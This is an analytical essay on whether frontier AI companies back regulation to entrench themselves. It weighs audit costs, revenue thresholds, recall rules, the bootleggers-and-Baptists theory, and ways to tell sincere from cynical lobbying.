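In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear, and blamed it for state laws that he thought were hurting start-ups. His argument follows Stigler's. Rules carry fixed costs that large companies can bear more easily than small ones, so a large company may welcome rules that it publicly describes as a burden. Sacks also has a side in the dispute, which is a reason to check his argument but not to dismiss it. A group he backs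 planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Rules can favour large companies even if they make the public safer. The economist Sam Peltzman, who developed Stigler's theory further, holds that established drug companies can handle the cost of proving a medicine safe far better than small innovators can (summarized in Conversable Economist, 2022). Similarly, a $1 million audit would consume a fifth of a start-up's $5 million revenue but almost none of a large developer's $70 billion.

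But if California required audits only of companies above SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, a $1 million audit would cost even the smallest of them less than 0.2% of its revenue. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a similar point about the threshold in reply to Sacks. One expert Wei and colleagues interviewed thought such barriers hardly matter when a single training run costs a billion dollars. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central AI regulator, concedes that technology companies have rarely lobbied for regulation that keeps competitors out.

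The entrenchment argument is stronger against other kinds of rules. If a law required developers to be able to recall a dangerous model, a company that publishes its models' weights could not comply, however large it was, because it can't delete other people's copies. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their best models without publishing the weights, so such a law could remove some of their competitors, though it might still be a good law.

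On the more generous view, the companies want a law because they are worried about what they are building and a developer that slowed down alone could lose its lead. One of Wei and colleagues' experts believed that some companies sincerely put public safety first. Another suspected that large companies want to turn their existing practices into law, so that they pay nothing extra while their competitors have to catch up.

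Moral and commercial motives for supporting regulation can operate at once. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons, while bootleggers supported them because they sold alcohol illegally on Sundays. An AI company can employ both kinds of supporter. OpenAI was asking for stronger safety laws in the same year that its president, Greg Brockman, was funding Leading the Future. Brockman gave $25 million, but after employees objected, he abandoned plans to give another $25 million.

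Public statements of support for regulation are weak evidence, because sincere and cynical companies would both make them. Comparing the statements with what the companies request in private would be more informative. Wei and colleagues report that many companies that support AI regulation in public are much less supportive in private. If legislatures published every amendment that a developer proposed, outsiders could see whether it had tried to weaken the duties that would burden it most.

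Legislators could also offer to fund small companies' audits through a levy on large ones. A large developer that cared mainly about safety should accept this because more companies would be audited, while one that wanted to burden its rivals would have reason to resist. The cost alone might make a sincere company hesitate, but the levy would be small relative to its revenue.

Support for slower development has to be judged differently, because the effect on competition depends on how the slowdown works. If every company had to stop training new models for six months, the leader would probably keep most of its lead. If no company could exceed a fixed level of capability until it had passed certain safety tests, the leader would reach that level first and have to wait while its rivals caught up. A leading developer that campaigned for the second rule would be risking its lead, which would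 be much better evidence of real concern than a general call to slow down.
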